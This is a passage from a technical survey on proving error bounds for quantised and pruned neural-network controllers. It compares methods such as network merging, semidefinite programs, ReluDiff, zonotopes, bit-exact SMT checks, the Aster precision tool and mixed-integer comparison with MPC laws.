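Many verification tools can enclose all the outputs of a single network over a set of inputs. Running such a tool on both networks and subtracting the results can give a very loose bound on their difference, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with two simple functions. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $2.1x$ covers the range [−2.1, 2.1] and $2x$ covers [−2, 2]. Subtracting one range from the other allows for the highest value of one function alongside the lowest value of the other, which gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The actual difference is $0.1x$, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1], so the bound is 41 times too large. Milder compression would hardly improve it, since subtraction gives [−4, 4] even for two identical copies of $2x$.

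Keeping $x$ as a symbol solves this example, since $2.1x - 2x = 0.1x$, but the problem returns with a ReLU because $\max(0, 2.1x)$ is not linear over the same inputs. A tool that replaces $\max(0, 2.1x)$ by its range [0, 2.1] and $\max(0, 2x)$ by [0, 2] computes a difference of [−2, 2.1], when the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1. Splitting the inputs at zero gives the exact answer, because both functions are linear on each half, but a network with hundreds of neurons that switch on and off within the region may need a very large number of splits.

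### Merging the two networks

A simple way to make both networks use the same input is to combine them into one. Cooke, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression*, stack the weights of a network with $L$ layers and those of its quantised version:

$$\tilde W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ \hat W_1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tilde W_l = \begin{bmatrix} W_l & 0 \\ 0 & \hat W_l \end{bmatrix} \;\; (1 < l \le L), \qquad \tilde W_{L+1} = \begin{bmatrix} I & -I \end{bmatrix}.$$

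After the first layer, the upper half of the vector holds the original network's values and the lower half holds the quantised network's values. The zeros in the merged network's weight matrices keep the two halves separate until an extra linear layer subtracts one from the other. The merged network's output is therefore exactly the compression error, and its largest output is the worst-case error.

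Merging the two networks introduces no approximation, so the tightness of the bound depends on the tool that computes the merged network's range. A tool for exact reachability analysis splits the input set into polyhedra on which the network is affine and finds the true maximum at their corners. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and merging doubles the number of neurons. Interval arithmetic takes less computation for each box of inputs, but it has to split the box repeatedly to become precise.

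Cooke and colleagues tested the exact approach on a random network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They truncated each weight and bias to four decimal places, a change of less than 0.0001, and found a worst-case error of 0.5008 for inputs between 0 and 1. The error is much larger than the changes because the weights had a standard deviation of 1, and a random 50 × 50 matrix with such weights can multiply a vector's length by about 14. The error was still small compared with the range of the network's outputs. This construction quantises only the weights and biases, and leaves the outputs of the hidden layers in full precision.

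Merging the two networks helps much less when the analysis tool is approximate. Paulsen and colleagues took a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, and rounded its weights to whole numbers. The range-analysis tool ReluVal bounded the output difference by [−25.76, 22.93] when it analysed the networks separately and by [−21.36, 19.13] when it analysed the merged network. ReluVal replaced each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a range of numbers, and the shared input no longer helped after that step.

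### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, describe both networks by quadratic inequalities. If a ReLU neuron has input $v$ and output $y$, then $y \ge 0$, $y \ge v$ and $y(y - v) = 0$. A quadratic inequality can also link a neuron to its compressed counterpart. As the ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference,

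$$(y_1 - y_2)^2 \le (y_1 - y_2)(v_1 - v_2).$$

The program takes as inputs the two sets of weights and an input set, such as a box, that quadratic inequalities can describe. It then looks for a weighted sum of all these inequalities that implies

$$\|N(x) - \hat N(\hat x)\|^2 \le c_0 + c_1\|x\|^2 + c_2\|\hat x\|^2 + c_3\|x - \hat x\|^2,$$

with the constants on the right as small as possible. Here $N$ is the original network, $\hat N$ the compressed one, and $\hat x$ the rounded version of the input $x$. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices that standard solvers can handle. Any weighted sum that works is a proof, so the bound is sound. It may be loose because a smaller bound can be true without following from these inequalities.

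Pruning needs no special treatment because pruned weights enter as zeros, and the method also covers smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. The main obstacle is network size, since running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory with the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the running time by 64. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) reports that the largest networks the method can handle have one input, one output and four hidden layers of ten neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which implies about 180,000 times the running time of that 40-neuron network.

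Li and colleagues also leave out the rounding of hidden outputs and all clamping. Clamped weights do not invalidate the bound, because the program can use the stored values directly. But if an input or a hidden output exceeds the device's number range, the real error can be larger than the computed bound.

### Following the difference through the layers

Two copies of a network that differ only in their weights have matching neurons. Paulsen and colleagues therefore bound the difference between each pair of neurons and pass these bounds forward, much as in the hand calculation above. If a neuron has input $n$ in one network and $n + \Delta$ in the other, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and $\Delta$, whatever $n$ is, so a small difference stays small even when the neuron's range is wide. For the network with whole-number weights, one pass gives [−0.53, 6.81].

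If this does not prove the desired bound, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again, comparing the gradients of the two networks to choose the split. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool tested proved more than 413. Proving that a network equals itself, a basic check, took ReluDiff less than a second. ReluVal timed out on the same check after several hours, and another tool, DeepPoly, cannot prove it at all.

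ReluDiff still loses some precision when a neuron may be on or off, because it then replaces $\Delta$ with a pair of numbers, which discards its dependence on the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) instead bounds the difference with sloping planes, which preserve part of this dependence. It also introduces new symbols for some hidden differences, so that errors derived from the same neuron can cancel in later layers. On another small network with rounded weights, analysing the two networks separately gave bounds of [−21.83, 21.12], and ReluDiff gave [−3.11, 2.56]. The sloping planes narrowed these to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding one symbol narrowed them to [−1.65, 1.18]. Adding a symbol for every neuron that may be on or off can make the bounds worse, so *NeuroDiff* uses a heuristic to choose which neurons receive one.

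Both tools can treat pruning as setting weights to zero, but neither covers the rounding of hidden outputs, which can matter as much as rounding the weights. In a four-bit example from Zhang and colleagues, a network with two hidden neurons had a largest error of 0.044 with only its weights quantised and 0.067 with its hidden outputs quantised too.

Their own method takes the original network, its fully quantised version, a box of inputs and an error limit to prove. It bounds the values in each network separately, then passes the differences forward, adding half a rounding step at each hidden neuron. Because a quantised neuron has an upper limit as well as a lower one, the method must distinguish 18 combinations of states for each pair of neurons, up from the nine needed when only the weights change. An interval version stores each difference as two numbers, and a symbolic version stores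 it as linear functions of the network's inputs.

If the limit remains unproved, Zhang and colleagues express the two networks and the rounding as a mixed-integer program and use a solver to search for an input that violates the limit. This step uses no relaxations, so with enough time it either proves the limit or finds a counterexample. In their experiments, passing differences forward proved 60% of the tasks. Adding the mixed-integer step settled 86% within an hour per task, and 89% when the solver also had the bounds on hidden differences. Those tasks involved at most 1,024 hidden neurons, but passing differences forward without the mixed-integer step also ran on a network of 4,890 neurons.

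Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges sometimes gives a tighter error bound than the forward pass. For one ACAS Xu network with ten-bit weights and the smallest input boxes, the symbolic version of the forward pass gave an average error interval 0.01 wide, against 3.67 for subtraction. With four-bit weights, the symbolic interval was 145.7 wide and the subtraction interval was 0.70 wide. Coarse rounding adds a large error at every neuron, and in the symbolic version these errors grow through the layers. Subtraction benefits from clamping, which limits the range of the quantised network's values. Both intervals are sound, so one can compute both and keep their intersection.

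Zhang and colleagues treat the networks as classifiers and bound the error only for the output of the predicted class. This is also not enough for controllers that choose the action with the highest output, because showing that compression leaves the choice unchanged requires a bound for every action.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form $\{v + M\epsilon : \epsilon \in [-1,1]^m\}$, a centre plus a linear combination of independent noise symbols. Affine layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. For a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, one encloses the graph in a sloping strip and adds a noise symbol for the strip's width.

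Debbas and colleagues extended this to the rounding and clamping in quantised networks. Enclosing the two operations separately would take two noise symbols and ignore how they interact. They instead derive one strip for both together and prove that it is the narrowest possible. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −2 and 3, the device rounds it and replaces negative results by zero, and the upper limit is out of reach. Their formulas give the strip

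$$\tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{2} \pm \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Treating the operations one after the other gives a half-width of at least 0.9 instead of 0.83. In a constrained zonotope, the noise symbols must also satisfy linear inequalities, such as this output being between 0 and 3. Computing the final bounds then requires solving two linear programs per network output. If either takes more than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound.

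Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with the symbolic forward pass of Zhang and colleagues. They used ten ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The input box extended $r$ steps of 1/256 in each direction from a single test point. The table gives the average width of the error intervals and the average running time.

| Method | $r = 3$ | $r = 6$ | $r = 13$ | $r = 19$ | $r = 26$ |
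|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic forward pass | 8.5 (422 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |
| Constrained zonotope | 1.4 (94 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) |
| Plain zonotope | 2.3 (1 ms) | 7.7 (1 ms) | 175.0 (3 ms) | 512.2 (1 ms) | 1108.4 (3 ms) |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70–85% narrower than the symbolic method did and took 65–80% less time. From a radius of 13 upwards, their intervals were at least 50% wider. The advantage at small radii comes mostly from coarse quantisation. At a radius of 6 with six bits, the interval width was 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for the symbolic method. With eight bits the widths were 5.1 and 7.6, and with ten bits they were 3.7 and 2.8, so the symbolic method gave the narrower interval.

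Debbas and colleagues pass a separate zonotope through each network, with separate noise symbols even for the input, and subtract the outputs at the end, so the method does not track what the two networks share. The width of the error interval is the sum of the widths of the two output ranges, and finer quantisation cannot bring it to zero. This probably explains why, at a radius of 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths while the symbolic bounds improved. It also makes the zonotope method's better result at six bits less surprising, since plain subtraction had already outperformed the symbolic method in some earlier tests with coarse quantisation.

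Debbas and colleagues tried shared input symbols with the plain zonotope, but the average width barely changed (361.18 instead of 361.11). Each undecided neuron still adds an unrelated symbol in each network, and these symbols presumably account for most of the width. Other researchers have used differential zonotopes to track the relation between two networks. Combining these with the joint strip for rounding and clamping seems the natural next step.

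None of these intervals is narrow. An interval of width 1.4 gives an error bound of at least 0.7, while the limits Zhang and colleagues tried to prove for ACAS Xu ranged from 0.05 to 0.4. The comparison leaves out their mixed-integer step, which can resolve cases that a single forward pass cannot but is far slower.

### Closed-form bounds for pruning

Rounding changes every weight a little, whereas pruning changes some weights by their full value. In exchange, the bounds can be simple formulas. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, considers methods that use second derivatives to estimate which weights a layer can best do without. If such a method changes the weights of layer $k$ by $\delta W_k$, then for every state $s$

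$$\|\pi(s) - \hat\pi(s)\|_2 \le \|\delta W_k\|_2 \Big( \|s\|_2 \prod_{l \ne k}\|W_l\|_2 + \sum_{i<k} \|b_i\|_2 \prod_{l>i,\, l\ne k} \|W_l\|_2 \Big).$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The bracket combines two estimates: how large the input to layer $k$ can be, and how much the later layers can magnify a change in its output. Computing it requires only the norms of the weights and biases and the size of the state, so it scales to very large networks and holds over the whole operating range. The proof works for any change to a single layer, regardless of how the method selects its weights.

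The bound is loose. For a network with seven weight matrices of norm 3, no biases and states of length up to 1, pruning that changes one layer's weights by $\|\delta W_k\|_2 = 0.1$ gives a bound of 0.1 × 3⁶ ≈ 73. Shamrai reports no experiments showing how far the true error lies below the bound.

The proof requires activations that are zero at zero and have a slope of at most 1. ReLU meets both conditions, but Shamrai also lists GELU, a smooth alternative whose slope reaches about 1.13. With GELU, the formula's bound can be too small by that factor for each activation the error passes through, or by a factor of about two over six layers.

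Shamrai's bound has a more serious problem when several layers are pruned. Shamrai adds up the single-layer bounds, using the norms of the unpruned matrices throughout. But after one layer is pruned, the bound for the next has to use the changed matrix, and setting weights to zero can increase a matrix's spectral norm. For example, suppose two ReLU layers without biases each use a 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix divided by 8, which has entries of 1/8 or −1/8 and preserves the length of every vector. All the negative weights in both layers are then pruned. For an input of length 1 with 64 equal positive entries, the formula bounds the change in the output by 8, but the actual change is 15.9, so the sum is not a sound bound. Using the pruned matrices' norms for layers already pruned repairs the proof, but the bound can then no longer be computed before pruning.

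*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) replaces the spectral norm with the smaller of two upper bounds on it, which would allow another repair. One is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the other is the square root of the largest absolute row sum times the largest absolute column sum. Setting weights to zero cannot increase either bound, so the values computed before pruning remain valid afterwards. But both can be much larger than the spectral norm. For the Hadamard matrix, both equal 8 while the spectral norm is 1, and the bound on the change in output rises from the incorrect 8 to a correct but loose 64.

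Pedley and colleagues instead bound how much return a controller loses when an adversary disturbs its observations. They prove that pruning cannot worsen this bound, but it can still make the controller more sensitive. In the Hadamard example, pruning lowers their bound on sensitivity from 64 to 32.5 but raises the true sensitivity from at most 1 to at least 16.9.

They also bound the return lost to pruning by $\alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}\, \|\Delta\theta\|$. Here $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the length of the vector of removed weights, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the outputs react to the parameters, $c$ depends on the type of policy, and $\alpha$ is $2\big[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]$ times the largest reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. Removing 100 weights of size 0.01 gives $\|\Delta\theta\| = 0.1$. For a softmax policy $c$ is 1/4, and $\mathcal{L}$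 is at least 1 in any network with output biases, so the bound is at least 495 times the largest reward. The returns of two controllers can differ by at most 200 times that reward at this $\gamma$, so the bound is uninformative. In practice pruning did far less damage. On three simulated walking and running tasks, Pedley and colleagues found moderately pruned controllers that kept at least 95% of their original return.

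### How much of the operating range the experiments cover

Apart from the closed-form formulas, which hold for states of any bounded size, the results above mostly concern small boxes. Cooke and colleagues covered the whole input range, but for a network with a single input. Zhang and colleagues tested boxes around five points for ACAS Xu and around 30 images of handwritten digits. Each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has 256 possible levels in their eight-bit format. A box of radius 3 contains seven levels per input, or $7^5$ = 16,807 of about 1.1 trillion combinations, or about one in 65 million. Even a box of radius 26 contains about one in 2,600.

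Covering all the levels with boxes of radius 3 would take about 69 million boxes. At 94 milliseconds each, that is roughly 75 days of computing for one network, though parallel machines could shorten it. Larger boxes would reduce the number needed, but the bounds widen much faster than the radius grows. When the radius rose from 3 to 26, the average width of the bounds from constrained zonotopes rose from 1.4 to 705.6. It is unknown whether the bounds would be as narrow elsewhere as they were around the one test point.

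With so few inputs, it is simpler to test every combination. Zhang and colleagues define the error over rounded inputs and give both networks the same ones, so each box contains finitely many input combinations. The largest boxes in their mixed-integer tests for ACAS Xu, with a radius of 13, contain only 14 million. A computer can run both networks on all of them in seconds or minutes and find the largest error, apart from floating-point effects. The full 1.1 trillion combinations would take perhaps a few hours on a modern graphics processor. This method does not cover the error from rounding the measured state, and it soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, because ten eight-bit inputs already have about $10^{24}$ combinations.

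## Choosing the number of bits and checking the arithmetic of the device

A device adds numbers in a particular order, rounds after each step and must handle results too large for its registers. A proof about a network with real-number arithmetic covers none of these effects, so it may not hold for the program on the chip.

### Proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

Double precision, the usual format for accurate computation, cannot represent the number $2^{53}+1$. If the processor rounds down, it computes $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ as 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ as 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to show that a verifier's bound can be sound for a network's real-number output but not for the output that the device computes. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from run to run, so the same input can give different outputs.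 Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

The problem also affects ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted small change to the pixels would alter the predicted class. They then took the permitted image with the smallest margin and randomly shifted its pixels by up to $2\times10^{-7}$ at a time. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and software implementation, they found a permitted image that changed the predicted class, which the verifier had ruled out.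 The five implementations ran the same networks, but 32 of the 82 failures came from the fastest convolution algorithm, which has larger rounding errors.

For most controllers, errors this small matter only near a limit. If the action values are accurate, the errors can change the decision only where the action gap is tiny, so the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. A torque that the proof places exactly at its limit could slightly exceed that limit. A safety margin can prevent this, but Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing unless it covers the numerical errors of both the verifier and the device.

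They suggest using quantisation to remove numerical errors. If all hidden values and all weights are multiples of 1/8, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/64. A numerical error below 1/128 then disappears when the device rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/64. Integer arithmetic avoids such errors, since the order of additions does not matter as long as nothing overflows.

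Overflow behaviour depends on the chip. An eight-bit signed register holds numbers from −128 to 127. Suppose it computes 100 + 100 − 100. If the register wraps around, the first sum becomes −56, and the subtraction gives −156, which wraps back to 100, the correct answer. If it clamps, the first sum becomes 127 and the final result is 27. A proof has to use the overflow rule that the chip follows.

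### Bit-exact verification

Integer programs are exactly defined, so they can be translated into logic. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) represent every number in the network as a string of bits. For each neuron, logical formulas describe the multiplications and additions, the shift that discards surplus fractional bits, the addition of the bias and the final clamping. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether such formulas have a solution, then searches for an input that violates the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for the integer program itself.

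A network that is safe at some precision can become unsafe with more bits. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a network that has two outputs. One output copies the input. The other does not depend on the input and is computed by starting with 1/2, multiplying by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again and finally multiplying by 8. The exact result is 3. Because the device cuts off the remaining digits after each step, the result is 3 with three fractional bits, 2 with two and 4 with one. For inputs between 1/2 and 5/2, this constant output is always the larger one in the exact network and in the versions with one and three fractional bits. In the version with two, the other output becomes larger once the input exceeds 2, which changes the network's decision.

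Both coarse versions have an output error of 1, but only one of the errors pushes the output towards the wrong decision. Each additional fractional bit halves the largest error that a single rounding can cause, so the guaranteed bound on the output error shrinks steadily. The decisions do not necessarily improve with each bit, and a proof about them holds only for the precision it was made for.

*Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) reports how often this matters for an 890-neuron classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits. The table compares verdicts on 244 images, where "safe" means that no change of one or two grey levels per pixel alters the predicted class.

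| Bits | Median time per check | Real-number network safe, quantised network unsafe | Quantised network safe, real-number network unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |

For a quarter of the images, the real-number network was safe but the six-bit quantised network was not. At nine and ten bits this happened for a single image, but a check at ten bits took about 30 times as long as one at six. Using gradients to search for counterexamples is much faster, but at seven bits it missed about a tenth of the unsafe images.

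*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) made the bit-exact check much faster. Its method first bounds the range of every neuron with interval arithmetic, then removes each clamp that can never take effect and shortens each number to the bits it needs. For a six-bit network with the same layer sizes, the median time over the solved cases fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. At the largest perturbation tested, the new method solved 54 of 97 cases, while the old one solved 1. Without the interval analysis, the new method solved only 107 cases in total, down from 318.

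These classifiers have 784 inputs, but for a controller with only a few low-precision inputs, testing every combination of input values on the device's own integer code is also a bit-exact check and requires no solver.

### Assigning a precision to each layer

Bit-exact verification checks a network whose precision is already fixed. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (2023) presents *Aster*, a tool that chooses the precision. Given a trained ReLU network, the range of each input and a permitted output error $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$, Aster searches for the fixed-point program that uses the fewest resources while staying within this error of the real-number network.

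A fixed-point number has a sign bit, $I$ integer bits and $\pi$ fractional bits. The integer bits determine how large it can be, and cutting off all digits after the fractional bits causes an error of at most $2^{-\pi}$. In each layer, the device rounds once after the weighted sum and once after adding the bias. As in the earlier layer-by-layer calculation, each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds its own rounding errors, but *Aster* keeps one bound per layer instead of one per neuron:

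$$\epsilon_i = \Big(\max_j \sum_k |W^{(i)}_{jk}|\Big)\,\epsilon_{i-1} + 2^{-\pi_i^{\text{sum}}} + 2^{-\pi_i^{\text{bias}}}.$$

To meet the error budget, the last layer's $\epsilon_i$ must be at most $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$. The paper's description applies the factor in brackets only from the second layer onwards, but the first layer also needs it to account for rounding errors in the inputs.

Take a network with exact inputs, one hidden layer and one output, whose output weights have absolute values adding up to 3. For a permitted error of 0.1, the budget is

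$$3\left(2^{-\pi_1^{\text{sum}}} + 2^{-\pi_1^{\text{bias}}}\right) + 2^{-\pi_2^{\text{sum}}} + 2^{-\pi_2^{\text{bias}}} \le 0.1.$$

With $\pi$ fractional bits everywhere, the left side is $8 \times 2^{-\pi}$. Six bits give 0.125, which is too large, so seven are necessary. A mixed assignment can keep seven bits in the hidden layer and use five and six in the output layer, for a total error of 0.094. Early layers often need more bits because later weights magnify their errors.

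To prevent overflow, *Aster* uses interval arithmetic to find the range of each result in the real-number network, and then requires that this range still fits into the register after adding the rounding errors. For example, if a sum lies between −3 and 3 and the register covers −4 to 4, the errors may total at most 1. Partial sums may leave the register's range as long as the register wraps around and the final sum fits, as in the calculation with 100 above. This argument about partial sums would fail on a chip that clamps them.

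The optimisation minimises an estimate of the total number of bits. The terms $2^{-\pi}$ are not linear, but $\pi$ can take only a few dozen values, so *Aster* introduces a binary variable for each value and requires exactly one to equal 1. The resulting mixed-integer linear program has few variables because all neurons in a layer share their precisions. After solving it, *Aster* gives the weights and intermediate sums enough extra bits to keep each weighted sum within its allotted error. A 32-bit program can have rounding errors near $10^{-9}$, but the common solvers Gurobi and CPLEX have tolerances no finer than $10^{-6}$, so *Aster* uses the solver SCIP, which can work to $10^{-15}$.

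The tests covered 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters, including ones for pendulums, cruise control, a drone and aircraft collision avoidance. For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and a permitted error of 0.001, *Aster* took just under 50 seconds and assigned each number between 18 and 34 bits. Daisy, an earlier sound tool for general numerical programs, took over 2.7 hours. On a programmable chip, *Aster*'s version of the controller needed 27 clock cycles per decision, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

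*Aster* found no assignment for three controllers, including the collision-avoidance network, because its estimated ranges grew to around $10^9$. Narrowing the range of one input of that network from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] made an assignment possible. For the other 15 controllers, *Aster* had no failures at an error of $10^{-3}$ and one at $10^{-5}$, while Daisy had six and nine, respectively. Where both produced working code, *Aster*'s was faster in five cases, equally fast in two and slightly slower in two. *Aster*'s programs are not always smaller, however. Daisy's assignments usually used fewer bits by Daisy's own way of counting them.

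The car controller uses 18 to 34 bits, far more than the two or three bits per weight in Kresse and Lampert's networks. Those networks only had to achieve a good return, whereas *Aster* has to keep the output within 0.001 of an existing network's for every input, and its error budget assumes that all errors add up in the worst possible way.

### How hard verification is in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the requirement, and the certificate is that input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial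 amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably larger.

Verifying real-number ReLU networks against linear inequalities on their inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks against requirements in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the output, is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE). They concluded that quantisation makes verification harder.

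Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer disputed this conclusion in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (May 2026). They showed that verification is NP-complete for networks that are already quantised, whether the requirements are linear or in bit-vector logic. With dynamic quantisation, the input to the problem is a network with exact fractions and a separate number format to run it in. They again state NP-completeness for linear requirements. For bit-vector requirements, the problem is PSPACE-complete in fixed-point arithmetic, and in floating-point arithmetic if the exponent has a constant width. The exact class for general floating-point arithmetic remains open.

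The extra difficulty comes from the number format as well as the richer language for requirements, to which Alsmann and colleagues attribute it. The language alone does not cause it, since verifying already quantised networks stays in NP even with bit-vector requirements. A bit width of one million can be written in only 20 binary digits, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. The hardness proof uses such long numbers to store whole truth tables. This difficulty does not arise on a chip with 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

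The proof for dynamic quantisation with linear requirements is less convincing than the others. It takes a short solution from the exact linear problem, but the device may be unable to represent that solution. If a network multiplies its input by 3 and the output has to be 1, the exact solution is 1/3, which no binary fixed-point format can represent. This problem does not affect the result for networks that are already quantised, because one can check a proposed input by running the network on it. Deciding whether the compression error exceeds a limit is in NP for the same reason, because a single input on which the two networks differ by more than the limit proves that it does.

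Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-number tools. This does not follow from the two verification problems being in the same complexity class, because problems in the same class can differ greatly in running time. Real-number solvers exploit the two straight lines that make up a ReLU, but rounding turns these into a staircase with many steps. NP-completeness also does not mean that a particular controller is intractable to verify. With a fixed number of low-precision inputs, the time needed to test every input combination grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

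### Setting the budget backwards

*Aster* needs a permitted error. None of the 18 test controllers came with one, so the tests used $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ throughout as plausible values. In a real design, the permitted error should come from a proof that the closed loop tolerates a certain deviation from the optimal controller. Engineers then subtract the existing errors from the permitted error and choose the number of bits to fit the remainder.

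Suppose a stability proof for the impact wrench holds for torque errors up to 0.020 newton-metres, and the trained network's output is always within 0.012 of the optimal torque. That leaves 0.008 for rounding errors. If rounding the measured state can change the network's output by up to 0.002, then 0.006 remains for rounding inside the network. For the small network above, whose total error is $8 \times 2^{-\pi}$ at uniform precision, ten fractional bits give 0.0078 and eleven give 0.0039, so the device needs eleven. A remainder ten times smaller would require three or four more bits per number. If the training error exceeded 0.020, no number of bits would help, and the engineers would have to train a better network or find a controller design that tolerates larger errors.

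When the requirement limits lost return, the value-loss bound sets the total error allowed instead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permitted loss of 1 leaves 0.005 for all errors in the action values.

The error budget usually overestimates the real error, so engineers may be able to save bits afterwards. They can remove a bit, measure the new version's largest error with a bit-exact check, and keep the change if the total error is still within the limit. They have to repeat the check for every version they consider, because the true error may not change steadily with the number of bits.

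## Computing the largest gap between a network and the optimal controller

Engineers can set an error budget only if they know how far the trained network already departs from the optimal controller. Tests at sampled states give only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because the worst state may lie between the samples. Mixed-integer programming can find the true maximum without listing states. Engineers describe both controllers by linear equations and inequalities, with a binary variable for each either-or choice, and a solver searches for the state where their outputs differ most.

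### A case small enough to solve by hand

Take a system whose state $x$, a number between 0 and 4, moves to $x+u$ when the controller applies the input $u$. An MPC controller with a horizon of one step solves

$$\min_u \; \tfrac12 (x+u)^2 + \tfrac12 u^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \ge -1.$$

The solution is $\kappa(x) = -x/2$ up to $x = 2$ and $\kappa(x) = -1$ beyond. The mixed-integer program does not need this formula. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a convex quadratic program satisfies and no other point does:

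$$x + 2u - \lambda = 0, \qquad u + 1 \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(u+1) = 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit on $u$ were relaxed. The last condition is not linear, but it only requires that either $\lambda$ or $u+1$ is zero. A binary variable $\sigma$ can express this choice:

$$0 \le \lambda \le 2\sigma, \qquad 0 \le u + 1 \le 1 - \sigma.$$

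With $\sigma = 1$ the input is at its limit, and with $\sigma = 0$ the multiplier is zero. The constants 2 and 1 are the largest values of $\lambda$ and $u+1$ for states between 0 and 4.

Suppose the network has a single hidden neuron and computes $N(x) = y - 0.95$, where $y = \max(0, v)$ and $v = 0.9 - 0.4x$. Over the permitted states, $v$ lies between −0.7 and 0.9. A second binary variable $\delta$ records whether the neuron is active:

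$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le v + 0.7(1-\delta), \qquad y \le 0.9\,\delta.$$

These inequalities force $y = v$ if $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $\delta = 0$. The solver maximises $N(x) - u$, and then $u - N(x)$, over all the variables. Fixing both binaries leaves a linear program, so in this case there are four linear programs for each objective.

| Neuron | Input limit | States | $N(x) - \kappa(x)$ | Largest error |
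|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | not reached | 0 to 2 | $0.1x - 0.05$ | 0.15 at $x=2$ |
| active | reached | 2 to 2.25 | $0.95 - 0.4x$ | 0.15 at $x=2$ |
| inactive | reached | 2.25 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| inactive | not reached | none | – | – |

The worst-case error is 0.15. Tests at $x = 0$, 1, 3 and 4 would have found an error of 0.05 every time.

Trying every combination of many binary variables would take too long, so solvers use branch and bound, which first lets the binaries take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve and gives an upper bound on the error, here 0.5. The solver then fixes binaries one at a time and drops every branch whose upper bound is below an error it has already found. If it runs out of time, its current upper bound is still sound.

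Constants in the inequalities that are larger than necessary make the relaxation looser. If we knew only that $v$ lies between −10 and 10, the relaxed problem would give 5.1 instead of 0.5, and the solver would take longer. Constants that are too small are worse, because they make the result unsound. If the program let $\lambda$ reach only 0.5, it would exclude every state above 2.5 and miss any large error there.

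### Exact errors for MPC laws

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, turned this approach into a general framework for functions whose graphs can be described exactly by linear inequalities in continuous and binary variables. These include ReLU networks, piecewise affine functions, the solutions of strictly convex quadratic programs, and any composition of these. The framework also covers clipping an action to its permitted range, because two ReLUs can reproduce it. Encoding an MPC law requires the KKT conditions for its whole planned sequence of inputs, but only the first input is compared with the network's output.

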